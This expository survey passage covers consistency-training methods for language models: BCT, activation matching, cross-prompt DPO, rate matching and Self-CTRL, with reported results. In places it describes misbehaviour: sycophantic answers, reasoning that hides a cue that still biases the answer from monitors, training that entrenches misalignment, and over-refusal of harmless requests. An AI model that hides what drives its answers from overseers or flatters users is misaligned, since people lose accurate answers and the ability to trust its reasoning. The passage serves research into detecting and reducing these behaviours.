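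The inconsistency score measures how far a model's probabilities for supporting and opposing something, such as euthanasia, lie from a common centre across related questions. Identical probabilities across questions score 0, and a complete reversal scores about 0.46. Large models did fairly well on all four measures. On paraphrases and topics, they were at least as consistent as people, though this comparison covers only the controversial American questions.

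Most base models were more consistent than their tuned versions. On questions about one topic, the tuned Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the base model and 0.29 for people. On paraphrases, Llama 3 was the exception, and its tuned version was more consistent than its base version. The tuned model's inconsistency varied much more by topic. It was near 0 on women's rights and near 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model's was roughly 0.1 and 0.2.

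Part of this difference may come from the measure. It compares probabilities, so it favours a model that gives no answer a high probability. Suppose a base model supports a proposal with a probability of 60% on one question and 40% on another. On a scale where complete reversal is 1, the distance between the two distributions is only 0.03, yet answers sampled from them would disagree 52% of the time. A tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer scores much worse when that answer flips. Differences between answers on the same topic are also not always contradictions.

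Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, found that instruction tuning generally improved consistency. They compared the base model LLaMA-7B with ten versions trained to imitate good responses to instructions, without any preference tuning. On paraphrased prompts about facts, the base model's top answers agreed 81.9% of the time, and those of the tuned versions agreed between 80.5% and 84.8% of the time. On classification tasks, all ten were more consistent than the base model under both paraphrase and negation, though some only barely. For negation, the base model scored 42.3%, and even the best tuned version scored only 51.9%.

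Fierro and colleagues suggest that instruction data contain many wordings of the same task, which could teach a model to ignore differences in wording. They also found that tuned versions internally retrieved more information related to a question's subject. A few versions still did no better than the base model on facts, so the choice of training data matters.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can even undo consistency that a model already has. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on one peculiar kind of response, such as code with hidden security flaws. When asked 20 times who it was, GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers every time, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Across the narrowly tuned versions, the effective number of positions per question was about 1.1 to 2.3 times that of ordinary models. The two least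 coherent versions also became much worse at arithmetic, so part of their incoherence may reflect general damage. When the researchers mixed ordinary data into two of the training sets, coherence returned to its original level. All these versions learned from example responses, not from preferences.

### More alike on one prompt

Tuning also makes repeated answers to a single prompt more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version.

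Liu tested a smaller model, Mistral-7B, at successive stages of training to see which stage made its answers less varied. The share of questions on which its answers did not vary was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Liu therefore attributes the loss of variety to DPO, but the effect in this model is small. In Tülu 3, the share was only 0.5% after a similar sequence of stages. The share also depends heavily on how answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, it was 40% when Liu grouped answers by wording and 79% when Liu used numerical representations of their meaning.

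Other studies differ on how much each training stage reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely two OLMo 2 models spread their probabilities when writing stories at different stages of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced this spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after instruction tuning, and suggests that the convergence may begin even earlier.

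Making a model's replies to each prompt more alike can raise or lower agreement between prompts. Suppose that before tuning, a model gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 in 60% of replies to the plain question, but in only 40% when the user suggests 14. If all its other replies give 14, its answers to the two prompts agree 48% of the time. If tuning raises the share of 7 to 95% on both prompts, agreement rises to about 90%. But if tuning strengthens the more common answer on each prompt, so that the share of 7 becomes 95% on the plain question and 5% when the user suggests 14, agreement falls to about 10%. In both cases, a user who repeats either prompt will get the same answer more often than before.

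### Comparisons that isolate preference tuning

A comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of instruction tuning, preference tuning and sometimes further stages. The table therefore groups comparisons by the training done between the two models.

| Comparison | Training in between | Agreement measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierro and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Instruction tuning | Between paraphrases and under negation | Mostly up |
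| Moore and colleagues, Llama 3 | Instruction and preference tuning | Between questions on one topic | Down |
| Moore and colleagues, Llama 3 | Instruction and preference tuning | Between paraphrases | Up |
| Liu, Qwen3-14B | Instruction and preference tuning | Between samples on one prompt | Up |
| Liu, Mistral-7B | DPO only | Between samples on one prompt | Slightly up |

The last row and the OLMo 2 results for the DPO stage both isolate the effect of preference tuning, but they concern repeatability rather than agreement between answers to different prompts.

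Two experiments described earlier come closer. Liu, Qi and colleagues used DPO to reward compatible answers, and agreement between languages rose. In Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with rewards from a model of human preferences. Neither experiment measures how ordinary preference data affects logical agreement. OLMo 2's intermediate versions are public, so researchers could measure this by testing the versions from just before and just after DPO on question families like those in CRTBench.

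## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Suppose a model answers 7 to the plain question about 56 and 21 but accepts 14 when a user suggests it. The plain question is the clean prompt. The wrapped prompt is the same question plus a cue that should not change the answer, in this case "I think it is 14, is that right?" In the simplest form of consistency training, the developer records what the model does with the clean prompt and trains it to do the same with the wrapped one, without needing to know that 7 is correct.

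Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance, where $R$ holds between two prompts if they differ only in what the user hints. The developer specifies which prompts belong together by writing the wrapped prompts used in training.

### Copying the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, known as BCT. In the running example it has three steps:

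1. Send the model the clean prompt and record its response, including any working. Here the response is usually "7".
2. Add a cue that points to some answer, such as "I think it is 14".
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The last step is ordinary imitation training. If $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the wrapped prompt and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before training, it minimises

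$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

This loss is smallest when the trained model's distribution on the wrapped prompt equals the old model's distribution on the clean prompt. In the running example, the probability of answering 7 after the user mentions 14 would rise from 20% to 95%. If the model's answers to the clean prompt don't change, the chance that the two answers agree rises from 23% to about 90%. A model that favoured 14 on the clean prompt would learn to favour 14 on the wrapped prompt too.

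Each term of the loss still involves one prompt and one response. The developer links the prompts beforehand by using the response to one as the target for the other.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right, because they wanted the model to ignore the cue rather than avoid the answer it suggested. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. On new sets of questions, this difference fell from 23% to 3%. It fell only to 16% in a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, so most of the effect came from pairing those answers with wrapped prompts. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

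BCT also reduces biased reasoning that raters would struggle to detect. Chua and colleagues read 971 samples of the models' written reasoning and found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's were coherent arguments for the wrong answer suggested by the prompt. A rater who could not check the facts might well reward such an argument. BCT cut the share to 15.1% without anyone judging the reasoning during training. However, it can also train a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences its answer.

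### Copying the internal activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) present activation consistency training (ACT), a version that matches what happens inside the model before it starts to answer. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which carries information to later layers. ACT compares the values in this stream, which are called activations.

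The idea came from an experiment that involved no training. The researchers recorded the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on clean prompts and substituted them while the model processed the wrapped versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Substituting activations at a single layer gave 65%.

ACT trains the model to produce such activations by itself. Its loss is

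$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,l}\Big[\big\|\, h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}},t,l}(x)\big) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ in a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ denotes the parameters before training. The loss is the squared distance between the activations on the clean prompt and those on the prompt with the cue, averaged over layers and matching tokens. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean activations as constants. Otherwise training could also reduce the distance by making the model process the clean prompt as if it contained the cue.

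Suppose the user puts the suggestion first: "I think it is 14. What is the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21?" The model reads from left to right, so the suggestion affects its activations on the question. ACT can compare these, token by token, with the activations on the same question in the clean prompt. The suggestion itself has no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues found training unstable when they tried to match activations at all positions, so they used only the longest ending that the two prompts share.

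This restriction makes ACT depend on where the cue is. In the original running example, the suggestion comes last, so the two prompts share little after it except the marker that ends the prompt, and ACT has almost nothing to match.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open-weight Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. They trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong option. They then tested the models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with wrong suggestions added. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model did not choose the suggested answer.

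| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Old responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models, but only BCT clearly helped on Gemini. BCT changed accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions by less than two points, and ACT changed it by at most 2.5 points, although ACT trains only on prompts.

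The last column shows the results of training each model on responses that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, instead of its own responses. Gemini became more sycophantic, and its accuracy on unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Stored responses can also go out of date, although the experiment didn't measure this. If a developer changes the guidelines for how a model should respond, a stored dataset still reflects the old ones, whereas BCT generates new targets from the current model.

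### A preference that spans two prompts

The DPO column is the most relevant to preference-based fine-tuning. For each wrapped prompt, Irpan and colleagues built a preference pair from the model's own responses, with its response to the clean prompt as the preferred one and its response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. In the running example, DPO would train the model to prefer "7" to "yes" as a response to "I think it is 14, is that right?"

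Both responses are treated as answers to the same wrapped prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and the usual DPO loss applies. Each response is labeled by the prompt it came from rather than by a rater's choice, so the data contain a comparison across prompts that ordinary preference data lack. Preference-based fine-tuning can therefore train for agreement between answers to two prompts without changing the loss.

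The results varied widely by model. On Gemma 2 2B, this method beat all the others, raising resistance to wrong suggestions by 23 points with almost no loss of accuracy. On the three other Gemma models, it added between 1.5 and 4.7 points, much less than BCT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced resistance by 13 points, the worst result of any method on that model. Gemini's accuracy on unmodified questions barely changed, at 89.6%, so the harm was largely limited to prompts with a suggestion.

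The mathematics of DPO suggests one way this could happen. Let $c(y)$ and $w(y)$ be the untrained model's probabilities of a response $y$ after the clean and the wrapped prompt. In pairs that contain responses $a$ and $b$, $a$ is the preferred one in proportion to $c(a)\,w(b)$, and $b$ in proportion to $c(b)\,w(a)$. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these proportions exactly when the reward is $\log\big(c(y)/w(y)\big)$. With that reward, the best policy on the wrapped prompt is

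$$\pi^*(y \mid \tilde{x}) \;\propto\; w(y)\left(\frac{c(y)}{w(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is $c(y)$, the same target as in BCT. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the policy past $c(y)$. In the running example, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the share of 7 above 99.9%, which is desirable. But the formula magnifies every difference between the two distributions, including those that have nothing to do with sycophancy. Suppose a stronger model answers 7 to the clean prompt 90% of the time, and 95% of the time when the prompt suggests 14. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the best policy would answer 7 only about 1% of the time.

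Real training stops well short of this limit, and real responses differ in wording as well as in their answers. Still, Gemini did not follow 86% of the wrong suggestions in the test before training, so many of its pairs probably contained two good answers, and DPO trained it to avoid one of them. Gemma 2 2B followed about half of the wrong suggestions, so its pairs more often contained a good answer and a sycophantic one. Irpan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer could do so by dropping the pairs whose final answers agree or by raising $\beta$.

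A later method avoids fixed responses altogether. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of the answer. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

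Training minimises the KL divergence from the frozen model's behaviour on the clean prompt, which is the prompt without the irrelevant cue. The frozen model's score acts as a reward for one response to one prompt. The rewards for different prompts are coordinated in advance, as in the cross-language reward of Liu, Qi and colleagues.

Three models adopted a user's wrong answer an average of 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT-style fine-tuning and 8.1% after training with this method. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, BCT-style training on sycophancy lowered scores on three general tests by between 15 and 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of their starting level. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, so it remains open whether preference pairs built from fresh responses would do as well.

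### Other internal targets

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each token. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, turned each part into a training target. MLP consistency training and attention consistency training minimise, respectively,

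$$1 - \cos\big(\tilde{h},\, h\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{JSD}\big(A \,\|\, \tilde{A}\big)$$

averaged over layers and shared tokens, and in the second case over attention heads too. Here $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the activations inside the MLP on the clean and the wrapped prompt. $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ describe how a head divides its attention among earlier tokens, and JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The first loss leaves the MLP itself frozen, so the model must learn to feed it the same information with or without the cue. The second trains the model not to look at the cue in the first place.

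In tests of sycophancy, averaged over five models, attention consistency training left about 2% of the original biased reasoning on new questions, and the MLP version left 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT, but this ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with several methods on the same data. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT removed at least three quarters of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, while ACT and attention consistency training removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, BCT removed the least.

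Methods that match internal states need a clean counterpart for the tokens they train on, and some failures have none. Gautam and colleagues had a user repeatedly reject Gemma 3 27B's answers, which made its replies increasingly frustrated. BCT nearly eliminated the frustration, because it can use a calm reply as the training target. All three methods that match internal states made the frustration slightly worse.

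### Cues that training did not include

A developer cannot list every cue that might sway a model, so it matters a great deal how training a model to ignore one cue affects its response to others. Chua and colleagues trained a model to ignore one cue, suggested answers, and tested it on eight others. The table shows six of the nine rates, as percentages. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of options, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

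| Influence on the model | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across the eight untrained influences, the average fell from 43% to 27%, a 37% reduction. The reduction was only 20% when the researchers trained with a single phrasing of the suggestion instead of many. Training hardly changed the effect of option order. Chua and colleagues think this may be because the order adds no text for the model to learn to ignore. There is also no version of the question without this influence, since options must appear in some order.

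Consistency training on one problem can also change a model's behavior on a quite different one. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT only to make Gemma 3 27B more robust to adversarial prompts, its biased reasoning on sycophancy tests fell by 58%. But when they trained the model on sycophancy with their MLP method, its frustration score under repeated rejection rose from 4.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale.

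Gupta and colleagues found that the effect is narrower than these averages indicate. When they trained models with the suggestion at the front of the prompt and then moved it to the very end, ACT and attention consistency training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. Training BCT with suggestions in four different positions also protected models against suggestions at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit at the front.

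They also examined a small group of attention heads that carry cues to the answer. In the trained models, resetting these heads to the state they have without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cue's influence but left the mechanism that carries it in place.

### When the user is right

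Suppose a model wrongly answers 14 to the clean prompt, and a user writes, "I think it is 7." BCT takes 14 as the target and so trains the model to resist the correct suggestion. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the suggestion was correct for 239 training questions, and Gemma's own answer disagreed with it on 144 of them.

As one would expect, on questions that the trained models got wrong unaided, training reduced the influence of a correct suggestion about as much as that of a suggestion of another wrong answer. The two reductions differed by at most seven percentage points. Gupta and colleagues then gave BCT better targets, using the known correct answers to keep or repair them. The models still didn't learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and they mostly resisted wrong ones less. Ignoring correct suggestions may be tolerable in arithmetic, because a model can check a suggestion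 for itself, but it is a bigger problem when the user knows something that the model does not.

Preference optimisation can do better if the preferences depend on whether the source deserves trust. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a task in which a source contradicts the model's answer and states how often it is right. The model should switch only if the source's stated accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80%. After DPO on preferences that followed this rule, the model decided correctly in 84% of tests, up from 64%. Imitation training on the same preferred responses reached only 50%. The training examples that favoured switching did not have to use the same questions as those that favoured holding firm.

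When the preferences ignored reliability, however, DPO only changed how deferential the model was overall. As Yang and Yeung increased the weight on accepting corrections, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of a source no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. The successful version also needed a known right decision for every training case, which BCT does not require.

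The copying methods also assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, they train it to repeat the bad behavior when the cue is present. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models that are already sycophantic.

### When no wording is the clean one

Training GPT-3.5 to ignore suggestions (BCT) did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked each test question in ten wordings and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where 0 means that all ten agree. The spread was 1.01 bits before BCT and 1.10 after. Consistency across paraphrases therefore seems to need separate training, but there is no particular reason to choose the answer to any one of the ten wordings as the training target.

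Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let the wordings vote. Suppose a model answers 7 to three wordings of the question about 56 and 21 and 14 to two others. The majority answer, 7, becomes the target for all five. If no answer has more than half the votes, the method skips the question. Leaving out a weighting constant, the main part of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^* \mid x^{(v)}\big)$$

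where $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(V)}$ are the wordings and $y^*$ is the majority answer. A second part picks out the wordings on which the model most confidently gives the majority answer. It then pulls the model's probabilities on the other wordings towards the average of this group.

The researchers tested the method on 11 collections of language questions, each with 4 to 15 prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two formats got the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on average. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Voting produced nearly all of the improvement, since the first part of the loss alone raised agreement by the same amount. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. It also rose on prompt formats that they had left out of training.

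Majority voting helps only where the majority is usually right. On a dataset that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's F1 score was 11.5 before training. The method raised agreement from 85% to 87% but lowered the F1 score to 10. The tests covered only small models and questions with a fixed set of answers. Using the method on open-ended replies would require a way to decide which ones count as the same vote.

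Both BCT and Flip-Flop Consistency give several prompts a single target, which is correct only if all the prompts should get the same answer. "Does 14 divide 21?" and "Is it false that 14 divides 21?" need opposite answers, so copying the "no" from the first to the second would train the model to contradict itself. For a negated question, the developer would have to reverse the target before copying it, and every other relation between questions would need a different rule.

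## Rewards computed on several answers at once

A developer can train a model without choosing a target answer in advance by having it answer several related prompts, scoring how well the answers fit together, and using that score as the reward in reinforcement learning. This reward is relational because it depends on the responses to two or more prompts. It can favour agreement whatever the answer is, which no sum of single-response rewards can do.

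### Adding φ to the ordinary reward

Pres and colleagues propose adding the consistency function φ to the ordinary objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \Big[\, J(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},\, y_{1:n})\big] \Big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the usual objective, such as the average reward in RLHF minus the KL penalty. If φ is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones, the weight $\lambda$ is the number of points subtracted for a contradiction.

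Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective "to prevent trivial solutions". A model that answers 14 to every arithmetic question, or refuses every request, never contradicts itself. The ordinary reward also decides which consistent answer wins. Suppose raters prefer "7" by two points after the plain question about 56 and 21, but prefer "yes" by one point after the question that mentions 14. Leaving out the KL penalty, the totals are:

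| Answers to the two questions | Ordinary reward | φ | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" and "no, it is 7" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "7" and "yes" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "14" and "yes" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "14" and "no, it is 7" | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The ordinary reward alone is highest for the contradictory answers in the second row. With $\lambda$ above 1, the model does best by answering 7 both times. But if the raters' preference for "yes" were worth two points and their preference for "7" only one, the same $\lambda$ would make 14 the best answer to both questions. The relational term rewards following the stronger preference on both prompts, whether or not that preference is correct.

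On its own, φ pushes each answer towards the one the model usually gives to the other question. In the running example, it pushes the plain answer towards 14 and the other answer towards 7. If the model could adjust its answers to the two prompts separately, the basic reinforcement learning update would push the other answer's log-odds about five times as hard as the plain answer's, so both would settle on 7. Training on φ alone tends to make both answers match whichever one the model gives more firmly.

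Pres and colleagues also describe two alternatives to a weighted sum. A developer can allow only models that satisfy φ exactly, or find the consistent distribution closest to the model's current distribution and train the model towards it.

### Making stated rules match behaviour

Self-CTRL, which Pres and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies a relational reward to a model's descriptions of itself. In one conversation the model states a rule for how it handles some type of request, and in another it answers a request of that type. A judge then scores whether the rule predicts the answer. If $x$ and $y$ are the request and the answer, and $x_m$ and $y_m$ are the question about the rule and the stated rule, the update follows

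$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x_m)\big)\, \phi\Big]$$

The first term in the inner brackets changes the answer and the second changes the rule. Pres and colleagues call training with only the first term "behaviour training" and training with only the second "explanation training". A mixture of the terms changes both the answer and the rule. In practice, the researchers use the model's most likely answer or rule as a reference and score several candidates for the other against it. When training changes only one of the two, the other is a nearly fixed target, so the reward resembles the coordinated single-response rewards described earlier.

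Their first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write strings of 100 flips for each coin. For 50 coins, they also taught it to write a short program stating the coin's bias. For the other 50, this fine-tuning included only flips. They used 40 of those coins for explanation training and held out the remaining ten.

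A program can judge consistency here. If the model's own flips contain $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a stated bias $p$ scores

$$\phi = \frac{h \log p + t \log(1-p)}{h + t}$$

For 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.3 scores −0.95, whatever the coin's true bias.

Pres and colleagues measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 if every stated bias matches the flips and 0 if the stated biases do no better than naming the average for every coin. Training on consistency raised $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten held-out coins. A comparison model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so consistency training taught the model to report unfamiliar biases about as well as direct instruction did. But ten coins is a small sample, and the comparison model was slightly better at stating the true biases, scoring 0.69 to 0.63.

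In the second experiment, on refusals, Pres and colleagues used 756 requests from eight of ten categories, such as privacy and criminal activity. The judge was the same Llama model, prompted to act as eight jurors with conflicting moral views, and φ was their average verdict on whether the answer followed the rule. The researchers chose conflicting jurors because they would disagree about a vague rule. In early attempts, the model often drifted towards the same vague rules, such as "be safe", for every category. The researchers therefore asked for concrete criteria, and when training answers they added a reward for not refusing unless the rule required it.

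To test the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and wrote new requests that the model should refuse and others that it should answer. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused under its rule. Explanation training raised this to 92%, and the model still answered 99% of the requests that its rule allowed. Behaviour training raised the 36% only to 62%, but it cut the model's failures on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. However, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Mixed training reached 91% on the refusal test and cut HarmBench failures to 3.5%.

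The agreement score also rose on two categories and two principles held out of training. The controls used the same reinforcement learning, but the judge saw only the rule or only the answer. In validation, the jury's agreement score reached 0.84 with explanation training and 0.42 with its control. The gap was smaller for behaviour training, at 0.77 against 0.61, and in the Gemini test the control did slightly better. A relational reward was therefore much more useful for improving the rules than the answers.

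What the model ends up doing also depends on whether training changes its behaviour or its explanation. In one example, a user asks the model to look through applicants' personal statements for signs that candidates from minority backgrounds might struggle at a university. The untrained model's rule forbade discriminatory content, but its answer offered to help. Behaviour training made the model refuse. Explanation training left it willing to help and produced a narrower rule, which ruled out things like recipes for explosives. The jury gave both results a perfect score.

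Self-CTRL also needs training requests on both sides of a rule, some that the model complies with and some that it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and the model's rules became only slightly more useful for predicting refusals.

### Matching rates instead of whole responses

Training a model to copy its response to a clean prompt (BCT) can hide the influence of a cue, because the copied response never mentions it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b with one cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models with that cue and five new ones on very hard multiple-choice questions. When adding a cue switched a model's answer to the suggested option, both models mentioned the cue much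 less often after BCT, for the trained cue and on average for the new ones. Controls trained on two copies of the same clean prompt showed no such drop, so the consistency objective caused it. The remaining bias would be harder to spot by monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Their alternative rewards only how often the model gives the suggested answer. It samples many responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ to the wrapped prompt the reward

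$$r_i = -(p - p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,(T_i - p)$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the share of responses to the wrapped prompt that choose it, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the share for the clean prompt. In the running example, these shares are 80% and 5%, so each reply that accepts 14 earns −0.15, and each reply of "no, it is 7" earns +0.60. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates meet. The reward ignores the rest of the response, so a model can write "the user thinks it is 14, but 14 does not divide 21" without losing points.

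On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching more than rate matching did. On new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching significantly helped gpt-oss-20b. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less.

A change in the mix of switches is unlikely to explain why BCT lowered the share of switches in which the model mentions the cue. Some switches happen by chance, and a model is unlikely to mention a cue that didn't affect it. If training removes mostly cue-driven switches, chance switches make up more of the rest, which could by itself lower that share. But rate matching reduced Llama's switching on new cues as much as BCT did, without the same loss of mentions.

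Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more sampling. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each with two prompts, and sampled 128 responses to each prompt, for a total of 16,384. BCT used 2,048 training pairs and 2,048 ordinary instructions. Rate matching can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for all versions towards their average. However, equal rates don't guarantee the same answer. A model that chose 14 half the time after both prompts would satisfy the objective, yet two users would get different answers half the time.

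### Treating opposing sides alike

A model's answers can also be inconsistent in tone and effort. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, study whether a model treats matched political subjects alike. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam, it listed many harms of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered narrower criticisms. A reader who sees only one reply may not notice a problem.

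The test covers 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One AI judge reads the two responses for each pair together and scores how evenly they treat the two sides. Another judge scores how helpful each response is, because a model could treat both sides evenly by avoiding every question.

The training reward, in contrast, scores each of the model's two responses separately. For each topic, Phan and colleagues first generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning response as fixed anchors. Gemini 3.1 Pro then places each new response on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and the reward is highest at 3. They multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive response gets a low reward even if it is balanced. On a separate set of prompts, they reward helpfulness alone. Because the reward never compares the two responses, it relies on the anchors to make them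 consistent. If the anchors are uneven, the model is trained toward a midpoint that isn't balanced.

After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's score for even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, as graded by GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training. The best model in the comparison without this training, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. Qwen3-14B's helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Phan and colleagues call this a measure of consistency, but it averages separate grades, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both. An average of 95.1% leaves little room for such an imbalance. On a separate test of whether models help both sides of a dispute equally, Qwen3-14B improved from 82% to 98%.

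### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

A bank's chatbot should give the same instructions to a customer who asks how to close a savings account and one who asks how to shut it down. Chatbots that look up documents before answering find this especially difficult, because different wordings can retrieve different documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that needs neither a clean prompt nor a target answer. The model produces $g$ responses to each of $n$ wordings, and response $j$ to wording $i$ earns its average similarity to the responses to all other wordings:

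$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,g} \sum_{u \neq i}\; \sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(y_{ij},\, y_{um})$$

The researchers used six wordings of each question and four responses to each wording. Comparing every response with all the responses to the other wordings would take 480 comparisons per question. They reduced this to 72 by comparing each response with one response to each of three other wordings.

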